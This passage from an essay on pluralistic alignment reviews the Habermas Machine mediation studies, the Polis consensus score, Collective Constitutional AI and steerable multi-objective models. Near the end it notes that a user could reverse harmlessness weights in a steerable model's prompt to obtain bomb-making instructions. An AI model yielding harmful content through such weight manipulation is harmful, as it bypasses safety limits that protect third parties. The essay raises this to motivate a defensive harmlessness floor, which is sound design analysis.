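Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, where one member of each group was the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for winning statements, but they weren't professionals. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

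People also changed their minds. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% before the discussion to 38.6% after. In a separate cohort of 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change. Groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the mediation process may matter more than the AI.

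The researchers used text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how much weight each side received. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own positions moved more often towards the majority, whose support grew in 29–32% of rounds, compared with 20–26% for the minority.

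The findings were replicated in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

### Later tests and criticism

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest test is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), from another Google DeepMind team. Parisi, Thain and colleagues asked groups of three to divide a real donation between charities after a five-minute chat. Their larger study had 675 participants and compared two kinds of AI facilitator with no facilitator. Neither kind significantly increased agreement, although participants preferred having a facilitator.

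The test left little room for improvement because the typical group already reached the maximum agreement score without a facilitator. Groups that agreed more also had more say over the final donation. The task differs from the Habermas Machine's, since people chatted live and divided money instead of endorsing a text.

The facilitators changed some decisions. The share given to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, fell by 5.5 percentage points with one facilitator and 3.8 with the other. The transcripts suggest that a facilitator could turn a member's unusual proposal into a reference point for the group by repeating it. Participants praised the facilitators for including everyone, but the number of messages per person was about as uneven as before.

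That finding supports a criticism of using endorsement to measure success. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025), which summarises a reply to the Habermas Machine study, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that people trust the system because they see it as objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so such trust could have raised their ratings. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the goal of deliberation.

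Tessler and colleagues expect the method to scale to hundreds of people, but minorities may do worse in groups that large than in groups of five. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model reads the contributions. The essay on AI mediation adds that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would count votes they wouldn't have cast.

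Some people may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The effect was strongest among people sceptical of AI. If they stay away, their opinions will be missing, like the opinions that Bakker and colleagues left out.

*Habermolt* (2026), a successor to the Habermas Machine, has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so that people don't have to keep reading and replying. Flechtner (2026) gives reason for caution about this step in *The Deliberative Deficit*, which reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five language-model agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' views were about a third as diverse as those of human participants. Discussion also spread the agents' views further apart, whereas it usually brings people's views closer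 together. These findings are weak evidence about the original Habermas Machine, where people supply the opinions and criticisms. The agents also didn't represent particular people. Doing so might make their views more diverse, although Flechtner reports that giving agents personas didn't reproduce the human pattern.

### Endorsing a text and living with a policy

A group statement answers one question for one set of people, while a policy has to answer millions of prompts, including many that nobody has discussed. A good answer on one topic can also make up for a policy's bad answer on another, but only the rest of the text can offset a member's objection to a statement.

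The consensus objective of Xiong and Singh also treats each group's weights and threshold as fixed, but deliberation can change them. A certificate of failure is therefore valid only for the weights and thresholds used to compute it. Suppose both groups in the lock example demand 0.7 and, after a discussion, each decides that 0.6 is enough. C then satisfies both, although the attainable set has not changed.

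Whether a lower threshold counts as progress depends on why it fell. Someone may have learned that the other group's worries were reasonable, or may have given in to a mediator that seemed neutral, and a developer who sees only the new threshold can't tell which happened. A person can also endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without accepting it as a rule for how a model should behave.

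### Statements that every group approves

Polis, an online platform for large discussions, looks for common ground without writing any text itself. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then sorts the voters into groups with similar voting patterns and ranks the statements by how well they do across groups. The Computational Democracy Project gives the formula for this score, the group-informed consensus:

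$$G = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}.$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of votes on the statement from group $g$, and $A_g$ is how many of them agree. The added 1 and 2 set a group's approval to one half before anyone in it has voted and keep a few votes from producing extreme estimates. Apart from this adjustment, the formula is the Nash rule applied to approval rates.

Every factor is below 1, so with two or more groups the product is always lower than the smallest factor. Unless the least favourable group is very small, that factor is close to the group's approval rate. This is how one group can sink a statement. Suppose 900 voters belong to one group and 100 to another:

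| Approval in the large group | Approval in the small group | Approval overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first statement is far more popular, but the second ranks higher. The adjustment limits how much a very small group can lower a statement's score. If all three members of a group reject a statement, the group's factor is 0.2, compared with 0.01 for a group of 100. A statement that 85% of every group approves scores about 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five, so scores from different discussions aren't directly comparable. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the lowest approval rate across groups that the organisers define in advance.

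Anthropic used the Polis score to choose principles for Constitutional AI, its method of training a language model to follow a written list of principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on statements for the list. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, rather than deciding how much approval was enough. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so every group's approval rate for each chosen statement was at least about 72%.

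### How far real groups disagree

The same project offers some of the best evidence on whether groups want different things from a chatbot. Across the 275 statements, the score ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70, so every group's approval was at least about 70% on half the statements. The researchers concluded that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave.

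People disagree more often about politics. In the main Habermas Machine cohorts (1,692 participants), members of the same group started on different sides in 77% of rounds. But the system's designers looked for divisive political questions, so that figure can't be applied to ordinary requests for help.

Groups can also agree on principles but weigh them differently. Both groups in the lock example want more helpfulness and more harmlessness, so both would probably approve "The AI should help people solve practical problems" and "The AI should not help burglars". Each statement would get a high score, and a constitution could contain both. But that constitution wouldn't determine whether the AI should give the instructions, because the groups disagree only about how much of one quality to give up for the other, and neither statement addresses that.

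Ratings of actual responses show more disagreement. In Ali and colleagues' study, older and younger participants' helpfulness ratings differed by about 40%, although the study's prompts and unfiltered model probably widened that gap. Participants in these studies weren't asked how good an answer has to be, so the results don't include the thresholds that the feasibility test needs. In a better survey, people from each group would rate the same answers on each objective, choose between answers that trade one objective for another, and mark the worst answer they would still accept.

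### A policy for each group

If the groups' demands conflict, a developer can stop looking for one policy. Group $n$ then needs only

$$\max_\pi \; \alpha^{(n)}\cdot S(\pi) \;\ge\; c^{(n)},$$

which is the feasibility test with all the weight on that group. In the lock example with $\beta = 0$, each group can get 0.8 from its own policy, so both can have the 0.7 that no shared policy could give them. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the uniform reference model, each can get 0.703, so the demands are only just reachable.

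Training a full model for every group would take a lot of compute. A steerable model avoids this by taking the weight vector as an input at inference time. One way to build such a model is to use the product formula to combine separate policies, one for each objective. Another is to write the weights into the prompt, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. This took about nine GPU-hours of training, a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each weight vector tested.

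Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, change the network's parameters instead of the prompt. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. For a requested weight vector $\lambda$, a layer of the network uses

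$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + s\sum_{t} \lambda_t B_t A_t,$$

where $W_0$ contains the original parameters, $B_tA_t$ is the adapter for objective $t$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. During training, the same $\lambda$ mixes the adapters and weights the rewards. The adapters therefore learn to work in combination, which they wouldn't if the developer trained each separately and mixed them afterwards.

They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with the model Qwen3.5-9B, using eleven weight vectors. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average scores for each objective.

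| Method | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 |

A model that takes weights as input may therefore barely change its answers when the weights change. In this test, two groups with opposite priorities would have received similar answers from the prompted model. The test used a different training method from *Which Preferences to Train On?*. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored higher on both objectives (5.59 and 8.49) than models trained for those weights, the better kind of which scored 5.04 and 7.75. Those specialised models can't have been the best possible for their weights, so a group with its own model may still get worse answers than it could.

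A steerable model needs the user's weights. Personalised RLHF infers each person's preferences from their comparisons. Like Mukherjee and colleagues, who work with groups, Park and colleagues use shared features, but they estimate separate weights on those features for each person. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that user's weights. If there are too few comparisons per person even for this, the developer can sort people into clusters and learn one reward per cluster. This gives each reward more data but ignores differences within the cluster. If a cluster contained an equal mix of the two groups from the lock example, its reward would lead to the original compromise again.

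A developer also has to check each group's results separately. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall rate of 50%. They also warn that a model given a demographic label can rely on stereotypes. Asking people for their weights, or learning those weights from their choices, avoids assuming that everyone with the same label wants the same answer.

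### When others have to live with the answer

Separate policies work well when an answer affects only the person who asked. If one user wants blunt feedback on a poem and another wants gentle feedback, neither has reason to object to what the other receives. Separate policies can't resolve a disagreement over a shared rule or a public statement, because all the groups must share one text.

Harmful answers fall in between. Someone in group 2 may want the model to decline the lock question because a burglar could use the instructions to break into their house. Giving that person a model that declines doesn't help if the burglar can use group 1's model.

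Suppose the two groups are equally large, and each judges helpfulness by the answers its own members get but harmlessness by the answers everyone gets. With the original weights and $\beta = 0$, the values are:

| Group 1's model gives | Group 2's model gives | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A | B | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| C | B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When each group gets its favourite answer, group 2 is worse off than when everyone gets C. In a better arrangement, group 1 gets the explanation and group 2's model declines. Both groups then get 0.64, and no pair of policies gives both of them more. Separate models still help, but each group gets much less than the 0.8 it could have if the answers affected nobody else. The developer also has to choose the two policies together, so the feasibility test must cover pairs of policies, not each group alone.

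Letting users set the weights makes this problem worse. *Which Preferences to Train On?* illustrates its method with a prompt that specifies 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, followed by a question about how to make a bomb. A user who wanted the instructions could reverse the numbers.

A developer can instead set a common minimum for harmlessness and let the weights vary above it. In the original lock example, where each group cares only about its own answers, suppose every group's policy must average at least 0.3 on harmlessness. Group 1 can then have the coin toss between A (full instructions) and C, worth 0.70 to it, and group 2 can have B (declining), worth 0.80, so both groups still get at least the 0.7 they demand. With any higher minimum, group 1's demand could not be met, so the groups would still have to agree on where to set it.
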